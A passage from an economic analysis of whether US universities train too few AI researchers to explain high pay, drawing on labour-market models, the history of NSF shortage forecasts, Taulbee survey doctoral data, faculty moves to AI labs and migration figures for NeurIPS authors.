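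- **The country has as many researchers as it needs.** Blank and Stigler considered this sense of shortage for engineers and rejected it, because it has no clear criteria, according to Köllő, Nagy and Tóth in *How to Define Labour Shortage*.

The case against universities is more convincing when it concerns how they respond to demand. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2000) argues that US policymakers subsidised companies' demand for scientists and engineers without considering whether universities could train more of them, and that the way higher education works limits the response. In the model, this means a low elasticity of supply, ε. If a subsidy raises demand by 10 per cent and the elasticity of demand is 1, employment rises by 3.3 per cent when ε is 0.5. When ε is zero, employment doesn't rise and the whole subsidy goes into higher pay.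 So universities' slow response could have made the rise in pay larger even if they didn't start it.

### What more graduates would do to pay

Suppose a country has 40,000 AI researchers, and 2,000 join and 2,000 leave each year. If universities then produce 20 per cent more entrants, the extra 400 make the workforce 1 per cent larger after a year, and pay is about 0.7 per cent (1 / 1.5) lower than it would have been. On a salary of $158,000, that is roughly $1,000.

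The effect grows as the additional graduates accumulate. In the table, 5 per cent of them leave each year, the same proportion as for other researchers:

| Time since output rose | Additional researchers | Increase in the stock | Reduction in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 400 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 5 years | 1,800 | 5% | 3% |
| 10 years | 3,200 | 8% | 5% |
| Long run (several decades) | 8,000 | 20% | 11% |

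The pay figures above imply growth of about 2.6 per cent a year after inflation, so ten years of additional graduates would cancel about two years of pay growth. Supply would have to grow about 4 percentage points a year faster to stop pay from rising. In a workforce of 40,000, that means 1,600 more entrants in the first year, an increase of 80 per cent, and a larger number each year after that.

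An expansion decided today would also have almost no effect on pay for the first five years, because doctorates take so long.

These results also depend on the elasticities. If they were 0.3 and 0.2, the reduction after ten years would be about 14 per cent instead of 5. Because the effect accumulates, a university system that has trained too few people for 20 or 30 years could raise pay substantially, even though one year's graduates have little effect. The example therefore gives much more reason to doubt that extra degrees would lower pay quickly than to doubt that universities are a long-standing cause of high pay.

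The model also has only one wage, so it can help explain a rise in average pay but not the extreme pay of a few people.

### When pay lags behind demand

So far the model has assumed that pay adjusts at once. But in the 1950s, US employers complained for years that they could not find enough engineers and scientists, which is puzzling if higher pay quickly ends a shortage. At the research organisation RAND, Alchian, Arrow and Capron asked in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* (1958) whether there was a shortage and in what sense one could exist. Arrow and Capron developed the best-known answer, the dynamic shortage, in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959).

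In a dynamic shortage, employers with empty posts raise pay gradually, while demand keeps rising. Pay keeps rising towards the level that would fill every post, but that level rises too. Arrow and Capron called the speed at which pay responds to a given shortage the reaction rate. Köllő and colleagues explain that it depends on institutions and on how many people have long-term contracts.

An internal NSF draft from the 1980s suggests another reason for slow reactions. A large change in starting pay would force most organisations to adjust their whole salary structure, so they tend to wait. The draft is in the record of a congressional hearing, which Marr transcribed in *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s*.

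*Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) works out where this process leads if demand rises steadily. The shortage grows at first, then settles at a constant size. Pay ends up rising at a rate that depends only on supply and demand, not on how fast employers react. That speed affects how many posts stay empty and how far pay remains below the level that would fill them.

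Suppose that the level of pay that would fill every post rises by 2.6 per cent a year, and that employers raise pay by 5 per cent a year when 10 per cent of posts are empty. The shortage then settles at about 5 per cent of posts, where employers raise pay by 2.6 per cent a year. With elasticities of 1 and 0.5, pay stays about 3.5 per cent too low to fill every post. If employers reacted twice as fast, the shortage and the pay gap would both halve.

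This reverses the usual link between shortage and high pay, because pay during a dynamic shortage is lower than it would be without one. An employer that can quickly raise its offers enough to fill its posts should have very high pay and few vacancies, while one with rigid salaries should have lower pay and more vacancies. As the theory predicts, the National Academies found that vacancies in computing are concentrated in national-security work and at universities that mainly teach. The government and public universities have limited freedom to raise salaries. If frontier labs can raise pay as freely as their offers suggest, their pay is better evidence of strong demand than of unfilled posts.

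Arrow also considered several linked occupations at once. When demand rises in one, some employers turn to similar workers in the others, and some of those workers move into the first, so pay rises in the others too. A rise in statisticians' pay, for instance, might partly result from competition for AI researchers.

### When students follow today's pay

Training causes a second kind of delay. In 1976 the economist Richard Freeman applied an old model of farm prices to this problem in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*. In the model, students choose a subject based on what its graduates earn today, although they will not graduate for several years.

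Suppose that 1 per cent more graduates lower starting pay by 1 per cent, and that 1 per cent higher pay raises enrolment by 0.8 per cent. A sudden rise in demand then has these effects:

1. The number of graduates is fixed for now, so pay jumps, say to 20 per cent above its long-run level.
2. Students see the high pay, and 16 per cent more than the long-run number enrol.
3. Four years later they all graduate, and pay falls to 16 per cent below its long-run level.
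4. The next students see low pay, 13 per cent fewer than the long-run number enrol, and after another four years pay is 13 per cent too high.

The swings slowly die out in this example, but they would grow if enrolment responded by more than 1 per cent. An appendix to the National Academies' *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) uses the model to show how employers' complaints of a shortage can give way to a glut of engineers with no change in policy. It also explains that pay settles sooner if students look further ahead or if employers can find people without waiting for long training, for example through temporary visas.

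Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, disputed the assumption that students look only at today's pay. In their model, the number of new students depends on the pay they expect over their whole career. If many others are already enrolled, newcomers should expect more competition when they graduate, and fewer should start. Ryoo and Rosen tested several assumptions about expectations against US data on engineers and found that enrolment was "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects and that a model with some foresight fitted reasonably well. If students do look ahead, the swings should be smaller than the cobweb model predicts, and high pay should attract students without much help from policy.

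This reply is less convincing for doctorates. Experts discussing the model at a National Academies workshop pointed out that doctoral training takes longer, and that students most need to know when demand will start to rise or fall, which is the hardest thing to forecast. Students may also overestimate their chances of success. And research grants create demand for doctoral students as laboratory staff, whether or not there will be jobs for them afterwards.

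The number of US computing undergraduates rose and fell in the 1980s and again around 2000, roughly as the cobweb model predicts, while the number of computing doctorates has been much steadier. The National Academies suggest that either would-be doctoral students follow the job market less closely, or universities can't expand doctoral programmes quickly even when more people apply. They also warn that a strong response to today's demand for AI could produce too many doctorates, longer spells in temporary research posts and lower salaries.

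### How earlier forecasts of a shortage turned out

Americans have worried about running short of scientists since at least the 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, commentators warned that the United States could lose its technological parity. Yet *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1958) pointed out that some engineers were losing their jobs in a recession at the time.

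According to Kuehn and Salzman, economists who examined pay, employment and graduate numbers, including Arrow and Capron, found little evidence of a classic shortage. Köllő and colleagues instead read Arrow and Capron as explaining a real shortage caused by very rapid growth in demand. The two readings are compatible if a "classic" shortage means a lasting failure of supply, since a dynamic shortage can happen even when supply is growing well. Blank and Stigler compared engineers' pay with that of other workers and concluded that after 1929 the supply of engineers had grown faster than demand.

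The most notorious forecast came from the NSF in the late 1980s. Peter House, who led its policy research division, circulated drafts that projected a cumulative shortfall of 540,000 people with bachelor's degrees in natural science or engineering by 2000, and 675,000 by 2006. The Scientist's *Analysts Debunk Idea Of Scientist Shortage, Citing Defects In Current Economic Models* reports that House expected the number of degrees to fall because the college-age population was shrinking and the share of Americans taking such degrees had long been stable.

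This shortfall was measured against the number of degrees awarded in earlier years, not the number of jobs. If universities award 200,000 degrees a year and then 170,000 a year for 20 years, the cumulative shortfall is 600,000, whether employers want 100,000 graduates a year or 300,000. As early as 1985, a reviewer at the NSF had written by hand on an earlier draft about doctorates, "Shortage depends on demand as well as supply."

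The number then spread and grew. The hearing record that Marr transcribed traces it through five documents:

| Year | Where it appeared | What it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | NSF working drafts | 540,000 too few graduates by 2000 |
| 1988 | Task force set up by Congress | Up to 560,000 too few by 2010 |
| 1989 | Chronicle of Higher Education | 560,000 too few by 2000 |
| 1989 | Press release, Women's College Coalition | About 750,000 too few by 2000 |
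| 1990 | Frederick Post, a Maryland newspaper | 750,000 too few by 2000 |

People used the NSF's figures to argue for more federal spending on science education and research, and a U.S. House committee investigated whether politics had influenced the figures, as Mervis reported in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*. Howard Wolpe, who chaired the April 1992 hearing, said in The Scientist that the figure of 675,000 might be accurate, but that nobody had reason to trust it.

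In *Falling Behind?* (2014), the demographer Michael Teitelbaum went further, treating the episode as one of several rounds in which alarm about a shortage led to more funding and more students, who then graduated into a disappointing job market. An article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking alleges that the aim was to let employers pay scientists less than the full market rate. The hearing record contains one comment that might seem to support this, a handwritten note on a memo from House that there was "no purpose in seeking to elevate salaries". But its writer added that better-prepared students might make supply more elastic, and so may simply have thought that higher pay would attract few additional scientists.

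The forecast's defenders reasonably pointed out that the college-age population was falling and that the forecast depended on students' choices. Richard Atkinson, president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, thought even a shortfall of almost 400,000 in 2000 might be conservative if students continued to avoid science, according to the introduction to his *Ominous Statistics Foretell Drastic Shortage Of Scientists*. Others pointed to growing industrial demand and an ageing faculty. If a warning prevents the shortfall it predicted by persuading more students to study science, it may still have been useful.

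The condition does seem to have changed. Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003) report in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* that natural science and engineering degrees per 100 Americans aged 24 rose from 4 to 6 between 1975 and 1999, though some of that rise may have come before the forecast. But this defends only the forecast's arithmetic about degrees. In the 1990s, unemployment among chemists and among new doctorates in mathematics and biomedicine rose or levelled off while the general rate fell substantially, which looks more like a surplus, at least in those fields. Butz and colleagues found no sign of a shortage in earnings either, though their figures covered all doctorates together and showed no trend over time.

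In 2000 the National Academies concluded that accurate forecasts of demand and supply for doctoral scientists and engineers "have not been produced". They advised the NSF to stop issuing official forecasts and to avoid models that subtract supply from demand without accounting for how people and employers respond. The warnings continued, and the board that oversees the NSF later called a decline in the number of Americans training in science an "emerging and critical problem", according to Agres in *US faces science shortage*.

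This record is a good reason to distrust projections based on degree numbers alone, but a weaker reason to dismiss the current claim about AI researchers, because their pay has risen much faster than other scientists' pay. That kind of evidence was missing in the 1990s.

### Five signs of too few graduates

Butz and colleagues distinguish five meanings of low production: less than in the past, a smaller share than competitors, less than the producers themselves would like, less than the nation needs, and less than the market demands. Only the last tends to correct itself, because it raises pay, which draws more people into the field. If universities were producing too few AI researchers in this sense, we should see five things. The first three would also appear if demand had grown very quickly, so the last two are better tests of whether low supply is the cause.

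1. **Pay rises at all levels.** New graduates and ordinary researchers should gain about as much, in percentage terms, as the best-paid. If pay rises mainly at the top, a general lack of graduates is probably not the main cause.

2. **Few graduates are without suitable work.** Unemployment should be low and falling compared with other graduates. It is also worth looking for people who have jobs that make little use of their training. Butz and colleagues suggest that a series of temporary research posts after a doctorate can be a sign of this.

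3. **Posts stay empty for a long time at competitive pay.** Employers' complaints are not enough. In Hungary, more than 80 per cent of industrial companies complained of a labour shortage while barely 2 per cent of posts were vacant, as Köllő and colleagues report. They also cite a study of Russian companies in which those that complained paid less than average and did not raise pay when they were short of staff. A long vacancy is therefore much better evidence if the employer offers as much as its rivals.

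4. **Pay is lower where graduates are plentiful.** This means comparing places or specialisms that have similar demand but different numbers of graduates. The comparison can easily mislead in either direction. Companies often open offices near good universities, which raises demand and pay there, and graduates move to where pay is higher, which evens out differences that would otherwise show the effect of supply.

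5. **Pay falls after universities produce more graduates.** The best evidence would come from an expansion that had nothing to do with employers' demand, such as one that followed a change in public funding. Even then, pay might only rise more slowly than it would have done. In the example above, 20 per cent more entrants lowered pay by 5 per cent over ten years. With pay otherwise growing by 2.6 per cent a year, researchers would still earn over 20 per cent more at the end of the decade than at the start, and only a comparison with a similar group whose numbers had not grown would reveal the effect.

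## How many researchers universities train, and what limits the number

The strongest official evidence that universities train too few AI researchers is the CEA's comparison of job advertisements with degrees. From 2015 to 2022, advertisements for AI-software jobs grew by 31.7 per cent a year, to almost seven times their initial number. Doctorates grew by only 2.9 per cent a year, or 22 per cent over the whole period, and master's degrees by 8.5 per cent a year. The CEA added that some universities limit places on AI-relevant courses or have more interested students than they can teach. If employers' needs really outgrew training by this much, a steep rise in pay would be unsurprising.

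### Why the gap is smaller than it looks

The CEA warned against comparing the levels of the two series, and subtracting one growth rate from the other is also risky, because not every advertisement is for a new job. When a researcher leaves Google for OpenAI, Google may advertise for a replacement, although the industry still employs the same number of researchers. If researchers start changing employers twice as often, advertisements can double even if the industry needs no more graduates.

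The stock of researchers can grow even when the yearly number of doctorates doesn't, so growth in degrees doesn't measure growth in supply either. The simple model of pay above uses the growth of demand and supply across the whole workforce. If demand had grown by 31.7 per cent a year and supply by 2.9 per cent, then with elasticities of 1 and 0.5 pay would have risen by 19 per cent a year and more than tripled by 2022. In the payroll records, average pay for AI researchers in industry rose by only about 30 per cent from one decade to the next.

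The size of the gap also depends on the choice of figures. The CEA reports in the same document that job advertisements requiring AI skills rose by 257 per cent from 2015 to 2023, or about 17 per cent a year. This rate and the 31.7 per cent could both be right if advertisements fell by almost half in 2023. Or the 31.7 per cent may be a simple average of yearly changes, which exaggerates growth when a series is erratic. If advertisements double one year and halve the next, they return to their starting level, but the average of the yearly changes is 25 per cent.

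Counts of doctorates vary even more. Stanford HAI publishes a count of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada, based on the specialism that departments report for each graduate. That count grew much faster than the CEA's, which covers a broad group of subjects.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for AI-software jobs | 2015–2022 | 31.7% | CEA |
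| Job listings requiring AI skills | 2015–2023 | 17% | CEA |
| New AI doctorates with a known job | 2015–2023 | 15% | Stanford HAI |
| Doctorates in all AI-software fields | 2015–2022 | 2.9% | CEA |

Comparing the two middle rows suggests that universities almost kept pace with employers, but this overstates how well they did, because 2015 was a weak year for AI doctorates. Growth from 2016 was nearer 10 per cent a year. Some of the growth may also come from students who now call their subject AI but would once have called it statistics or robotics. Demand probably did outgrow supply, as the rise in pay suggests, but the CEA's comparison greatly overstates by how much.

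### Record degrees and falling admissions

More recent figures come from *Doctoral Programs*, part of the 2025 Taulbee survey by the Computing Research Association (CRA). The 63 departments that answered every year from 2020 to 2025 awarded 897 doctorates in computer science in 2020 and a record 1,351 in 2025. That is an increase of 50.6 per cent, or 8.5 per cent a year, three times the CEA's rate for the earlier period.

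Using a fixed group of departments matters because the set that responds to the survey keeps changing. According to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 182 departments took part in 2022, 157 in 2024 and 141 in 2025, so a raw total could fall even if every department grew.

AI doctorates have grown faster than computing doctorates as a whole. Stanford HAI's count of AI doctorates doubled from 219 in 2020 to 442 in 2024, while all computer science doctorates in the CRA's fixed group rose by 30 per cent. However, 2020 was a weak year for AI doctorates. A department can train more AI researchers without adding places if its students switch from databases to machine learning. Limits on doctoral places therefore restrict computing as a whole more than they restrict AI.

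New enrolment, however, has fallen since its peak in 2021, when the fixed group took in 1,714 new doctoral students in computer science. In 2025 it took in 1,446, which was 15 per cent fewer than in 2024 but 17.8 per cent more than in 2020.

Because a doctorate takes so long, degrees can reach a record while admissions fall. The fixed group has about 10,000 students and admits roughly 1,500 a year, which implies an average stay of six to seven years. Most of the record 2021 intake should therefore graduate between 2026 and 2028, and the smaller 2025 intake from about 2031. The CRA suggests that degrees may already be at or near their peak because the large intakes of 2020 to 2022 are finishing, but that seems too early. Elsewhere in the survey, the CRA expects the fall in admissions to reduce doctorates in the early 2030s.

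So the fall in admissions cannot explain what companies pay today. At the moment they can choose from more new computing doctorates than ever.

### Where new AI doctorates go to work

If companies were short of new AI doctorates in general, they should have hired most of the extra graduates. They did so until 2022, but not in the following two years:

| First job | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
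| Industry | 153 | 280 | 288 |
| Universities | 61 | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 219 | 362 | 442 |

Between 2020 and 2022, companies hired 127 of the 143 additional graduates. Between 2022 and 2024, they hired 8 of the 80 additional graduates, while universities hired 66. Stanford HAI thinks this shift challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities.

The near-standstill in industry may partly reflect a drop in the number of computer science departments answering the survey, from 146 in 2022 to 129 in 2024. If the missing departments had sent as many graduates to industry, on average, as the rest, the 2024 figure would be about 326 instead of 288. That estimate is probably too high, because big research departments tend to answer more reliably than small ones. Industry's share of graduates, which fell from 77 to 65 per cent, is a safer measure because missing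 departments affect both the number going to industry and the total.

Weaker demand from companies could explain the fall in industry's share. Technology companies cut many jobs in late 2022 and 2023. Across all computing doctorates from US universities in the CRA's fixed group, industry's share fell from 63.1 per cent in 2022 to 54.8 per cent in 2024, then recovered to 61.4 per cent in 2025. If AI doctorates followed the same path, Stanford HAI's series ends at the low point, and the swing towards universities was temporary.

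A change in graduates' preferences is a less likely cause. Many AI doctoral students like university research, but their preferences would have had to shift towards universities just as companies' top offers were becoming far larger. Visas may have played some part. More than half of US doctorates in AI-software fields go to people from abroad, and a university can sponsor a skilled-worker visa without entering the annual lottery that most companies face. But this exemption long predates 2022, so it better explains why foreign graduates take university jobs at all than why more of them did so in 2024.

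Some of the new university jobs were probably temporary, which can be a sign of a surplus. Computing departments hired 113 new doctorates in 2025, 57 of them as postdocs, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. But only 11 of the 1,515 new US computing doctorates whose situation was known in 2025 were unemployed. Departments did not know what had become of another 578, so more may have been unemployed, but there is no sign of a glut.

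Companies were hardly more eager to hire new AI PhDs in 2024 than in 2022, but the most extreme pay offers came in 2025. This is fairly strong evidence against a general shortage of new PhDs having caused those offers. Companies may still have been short of the few best graduates, but that shortage wouldn't show up in a count of first jobs.

### From application to doctorate

Plenty of people apply for doctoral places. In the CRA's fixed group, applications from abroad rose by 88 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and domestic applications by 44 per cent. The latest figures for all departments that answered are:

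| Step, 2025 survey | Total | Departments reporting | Average per department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 47,267 | 125 | 378 |
| Offers | 5,955 | 141 | 42 |
| New students | 3,140 | 141 | 22 |
| Passed qualifying exam | 2,400 | 93 | 26 |
| Passed thesis defence | 1,583 | 94 | 17 |
| Doctorates awarded | 2,198 | 109 | 20 |

Dividing total offers by total applications suggests that about 13 per cent of applications lead to an offer. But fewer departments reported applications than offers, and dividing the averages per department gives 11 per cent. The table also shows more doctorates than successful thesis defences, which is possible only if different sets of departments answered the two questions.

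Repeat applications are a bigger problem. Someone who applies to eight departments is counted eight times. If everyone did that, the 47,267 applications would come from about 5,900 people, and more than half of them would have found a place. If people applied to three departments on average, there would be about 15,800 applicants, and one in five would have. The growth in applications may also mean that each person is applying to more departments. The figures make it unlikely that universities are struggling to find applicants, but they don't show how many good candidates go without a place.

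Offering a doctoral place in computing commits the department to several years of spending, because the students usually receive a stipend rather than pay fees. The Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support* gives a median stipend of about $27,000 for nine months' work as a research assistant, or roughly $165,000 over six years, before tuition and summer pay. Master's students usually pay fees, which helps explain why universities expanded those courses much faster. Stanford HAI counts 82 per cent more master's graduates in AI-software fields in 2024 than in 2022.

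Each student also needs a supervisor. The median computing programme awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each professor who has a permanent post or is on track for one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimated from publication records in 2021 that at least 900 such professors in the United States could supervise doctoral research in AI. Multiplying the two figures gives about 400 AI doctorates a year, close to the 442 that Stanford HAI counted in the United States and Canada. Doubling the output would take roughly 900 more professors at the same rate, or much larger research groups.

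Some doctoral students leave before they finish, and in 2020 a few departments complained to the CRA that companies were hiring their students early. These students add to the supply of researchers but aren't counted among new doctorates. The CEA notes that OpenAI has also hired researchers just out of high school. For companies that hire researchers without doctorates, the number of doctorates is a poor measure of supply.

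### What limits the number of places

Money for doctoral students comes mainly from universities, whose funding depends on teaching needs, and from outside funders, who pay mostly through research grants. Universities pay for 99 per cent of teaching assistants, whom they need to teach undergraduates and master's students. Outside funders pay for about 60 per cent of research assistants and support a third of all students in the CRA's figures. Grants also support many students beyond computing. At the universities that share their grant records with the research institute IRIS (2026), students made up 58.3 per cent of everyone working on NSF awards in 2025.

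A lack of grant money does not obviously explain the fall in new students. The median department's spending from outside sources rose by 16.1 per cent in 2025, to $10.0 million, according to the CRA. The increase was concentrated in departments that already had a lot of outside money. Spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while in the bottom quarter it hardly changed. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. Last year's spending may also matter less than the money professors expect, since a professor who fears losing a grant will hesitate to take on a student for six years.

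Departments may have admitted fewer doctoral students because they need fewer teaching assistants and have less money to pay them. Total enrolment in computer science master's courses fell by roughly 26 per cent in 2025, which the CRA expects to reduce departments' revenue, and undergraduate enrolment also fell. This explanation is plausible, but the survey had no question about why departments cut their intake.

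The number of professors limits how many researchers universities can train, but not rigidly. In a fixed group of 89 departments, tenure-track faculty grew by about 12 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Doctoral enrolment in computer science grew by 25 per cent over the same period in the other fixed group, so each professor probably had about a tenth more students. In 2025 faculty numbers fell at every rank, by about 5 per cent in total, although some of the fall may be reclassification because the CRA introduced formal definitions of the ranks that year. Even if the whole fall was real, it was much smaller than the 15 per cent fall in new students.

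Visas seem to explain only part of the limit on student numbers. In 2025, about 47 per cent of offers to foreign applicants led to enrolment, against 53 per cent of offers to US residents. If foreign applicants had enrolled at the same rate as US residents, departments would have had about 260 more new students, an increase of 8 per cent. Visas don't account for all of that difference, since foreign applicants are more likely to have offers in other countries. The comparison is also uncertain because departments did not report where another 247 new students came from. The effect of visas may grow, since most people starting in autumn 2025 had applied before visa policies tightened that year, and Stanford HAI expects the number of foreign graduates to fall in the coming years.

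A lack of computing equipment limits what students can learn more than it limits how many can enrol. Many departments admit students who will never train a large model. These students graduate with the same degree as those who have trained one, but may be worth much less to a frontier lab.

Money therefore looks like the most important limit, followed by supervision. One pay package of $10 million a year would cover the stipends of more than 350 research assistants. But high pay in industry gives universities very little extra income to train more people, because the university pays for the training while the graduate and the employer receive nearly all of the financial benefit.

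### Too few candidates or too few posts?

CSET examined the supply of professors with data up to 2020. It started from a mismatch: between 2011 and 2020, the number of computer science students in departments that answered the Taulbee survey tripled to 182,000, while faculty grew by 43 per cent. More than 90 per cent of departments said in 2018 that they had too few faculty. Most policymakers blamed companies for luring away professors and new doctorates. CSET thought a lack of funded posts was the more likely cause, for these reasons:

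- **Departures were steady.** Companies had accounted for between 11 and 18 per cent of departures each year since 2003. In 2020, 32 per cent of departments said they had lost faculty to industry, but 38 per cent said they had hired someone from it.
- **Graduates still wanted university jobs.** Of 398 doctoral students specialising in AI, 71 per cent were interested in research posts at universities, compared with 90 per cent for research in industry.
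- **Searches succeeded as often as before.** Departments had filled 70 to 80 per cent of tenure-track vacancies every year or so since 2008. If candidates had become scarce, the rate should have fallen once companies began investing heavily in AI around 2012.
- **AI posts were not especially hard to fill.** In 2019, AI and related specialisms made up about 18 per cent of advertised posts but 26 per cent of hires.

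CSET blamed rigid university budgets for the slow growth in posts. If CSET was right, money for new posts would produce more professors. But if the limit was a shortage of candidates, the money would mostly raise professors' salaries, as in the earlier example of a subsidy when supply can't respond.

The evidence on searches is less decisive than it looks. CSET itself pointed out that if two universities each hire a professor from the other, both searches succeed but the country gains no professors. A search can also succeed because the department settled for a weaker candidate. More importantly, the number of posts depends on what each one costs. A department with $2 million a year for salaries can employ ten professors at $200,000 or eight at $250,000. If competition from companies pushes up the salary needed, the department will advertise fewer posts and may fill the same share of them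 as before. High pay in industry can therefore contribute to a shortage of posts.

The newest figures support CSET, with a similar qualification. In 2025 departments filled 78 per cent of their vacancies for assistant professors, the most junior tenure-track rank, and 72 per cent for full professors. They filled only 57 per cent for associate professors, but there were just 46 such vacancies. Rejected offers made up 46 per cent of the reasons for failure, and a lack of suitable candidates made up 21 per cent. The CRA concludes that a shortage of qualified candidates was not the main problem. Yet rejected offers can also point to a shortage in the economists' sense if the candidates went to companies, because the salary was then probably too low. The country lost nothing when candidates chose another university instead. The survey doesn't record where they went.

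Few existing academic staff left for companies. Departments reported 267 departures in 2025, of which 105 were retirements and 101 were moves to other academic jobs. Only 20 people (7.5 per cent of the departures) took jobs outside academia, well below the range CSET found. Those 20 were less than half a per cent of the roughly 5,600 staff in the departments that reported their size. The payroll study's departure rates are several times higher, mainly because they include new graduates.

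### The departures of 2026

The CRA finished collecting these figures in February 2026, before a wave of professors moved to AI companies that summer. 张 describes the moves in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which summarises a report by the technology news site The Information. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had gone to Google DeepMind on leave in March. Joey Gonzalez, a professor at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply and the consequences were worse than most people realised. He expected most colleagues on leave to stay in industry, because it would be hard to give up a company's resources and return to research with poorly equipped students.

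爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) cites a larger number, The Atlantic's rough count of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. That total built up over several years and may include people who never supervised AI students. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic had hired three economics professors since May, and that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, announced a move to OpenAI minutes after winning his field's most prestigious award. Their departures hurt their universities but hardly reduce the number of AI doctorates.

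Even if all 80 had been AI supervisors and nobody replaced them, universities would lose only about 36 AI doctorates a year (0.45 per supervisor), or 8 per cent of the 2024 total. In the earlier example of a country with 40,000 AI researchers, that loss would raise pay by about half a per cent after ten years.

This calculation's main weakness is that it treats all supervisors alike. Frontier labs probably recruit unusually good professors, whose students may be the ones the labs most want to hire later. Losses are also clustered, with the 20 moves out of academia in 2025 coming from only 14 departments. When several supervisors leave one department, those who remain have more students and more teaching, which CSET warned could make industry more attractive to them too.

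When companies hire professors, how much supervision universities lose depends largely on whether the professors stay on part-time. Before ChatGPT, companies such as Google DeepMind and Meta often let established academics do this, so they could go on teaching and supervising. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) found professors divided over whether such arrangements had become rarer. If they have, universities now lose more supervision with each hire than they did ten years ago.

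The 2026 departures are evidence that CSET underestimated the pull of industry. They are weaker evidence that a lack of professors caused today's pay, because the students these professors would have admitted in 2026 would not have reached the job market until the early 2030s.

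## Migration, and what China's larger supply shows

Migration can change a country's supply of AI researchers even if its universities train the same number, because some foreign students leave after graduating and some researchers trained abroad arrive. International students earned nearly 60 per cent of AI-related doctorates at American universities over the last decade, according to NSPC Batten (2026), a policy centre at the University of Virginia. Among new computer science doctoral students in 2025 whose departments knew their residency, 70 per cent were non-residents, according to CRA figures.

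Suppose American universities award 100 AI doctorates a year, 60 of them to foreign students, and all 40 Americans stay. If 90 per cent of the foreign graduates stay too, the country gains 94 researchers. If only 60 per cent stay, it gains 76, which is 19 per cent fewer, although universities have trained the same number of people. In the earlier example of a workforce of 40,000, a change of about that size in the number of entrants changed pay by 5 per cent after ten years.

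Migrants are also prominent among the best-paid researchers. Half the original members of Meta's superintelligence team came from China, according to a leaked list cited in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post article by Damien Ma of the think tank Carnegie China. Without migration, American labs would presumably be bidding for even fewer people.

### Where the authors at one conference work

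In September 2026 Ma and Binyi Yang published a study of these movements for Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment. They traced 10,280 authors at NeurIPS 2025, about 40 per cent of the total, from first degree to current employer. The career histories came from OpenReview, the website that NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own details. AI coding tools helped process the data and people checked the results, as Stan (2026) notes in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

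The study treats the country of someone's first degree as their country of origin. It continues a series that another think tank, MacroPolo, ran until closing in 2025. The 2019 figures below come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which used the data from the series' first edition.

| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
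| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

China's share of these researchers grew after 2022 because more authors had studied there and a larger proportion of them stayed. If that proportion had remained at 57 per cent, China's share would have reached about 33 per cent instead of 41, so the two causes contributed roughly equally.

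Carnegie reports that the United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025, while China had a net loss of 1,729. These figures almost certainly cover whole careers, not just moves made in 2025. In The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, 34.2 per cent of the sampled researchers, or about 3,520 people, work in the United States. About 13 per cent of the sample, or 1,340 people, took their first degree there. The difference is 2,180, very close to the reported gain. Since 89 per cent of those graduates stayed, about two-thirds of the sampled researchers working in the United States must have taken their first degree abroad.

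The number of researchers working in a country can grow while its share of the total falls. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number working in the United States rose by roughly 60 per cent while their share fell, and the number of Chinese-trained authors working outside China nearly doubled even though a larger proportion stayed in China. These numbers matter more than the share for pay in the United States. Some of the growth may come from a wider range of people submitting papers, so the number of researchers a frontier lab would want has probably grown less.

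Conference authorship is a reasonable measure of who publishes good research, but it misses many people at frontier labs. Google was the leading workplace in 2022, but in 2025 the top three were Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST. Google's researchers did not all leave, so part of the American decline may only reflect company staff who stopped publishing. The 69 per cent who "work" in China may also include doctoral students, as the 2019 edition's count did, and some of them will go abroad later.

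Other counts differ by about five percentage points. The Economist found that 51 per cent of NeurIPS authors in 2025 began their careers in China, while Carnegie found 57 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share of authors in 2022 at 42 per cent, not 46. These differences are too small to reverse the trend, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact gap between the two countries.

### Fewer arrivals, but still a gain

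Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year.

This is compatible with Carnegie's net gain because most of the people in that gain probably arrived years ago, while Stanford HAI counts recent moves. The two sources also cover different people. Stanford HAI's data come from the company Zeki, which identifies talent outside China, so they may miss many of the researchers who arrive from China, the largest source country. They may also miss students who arrive before publishing anything.

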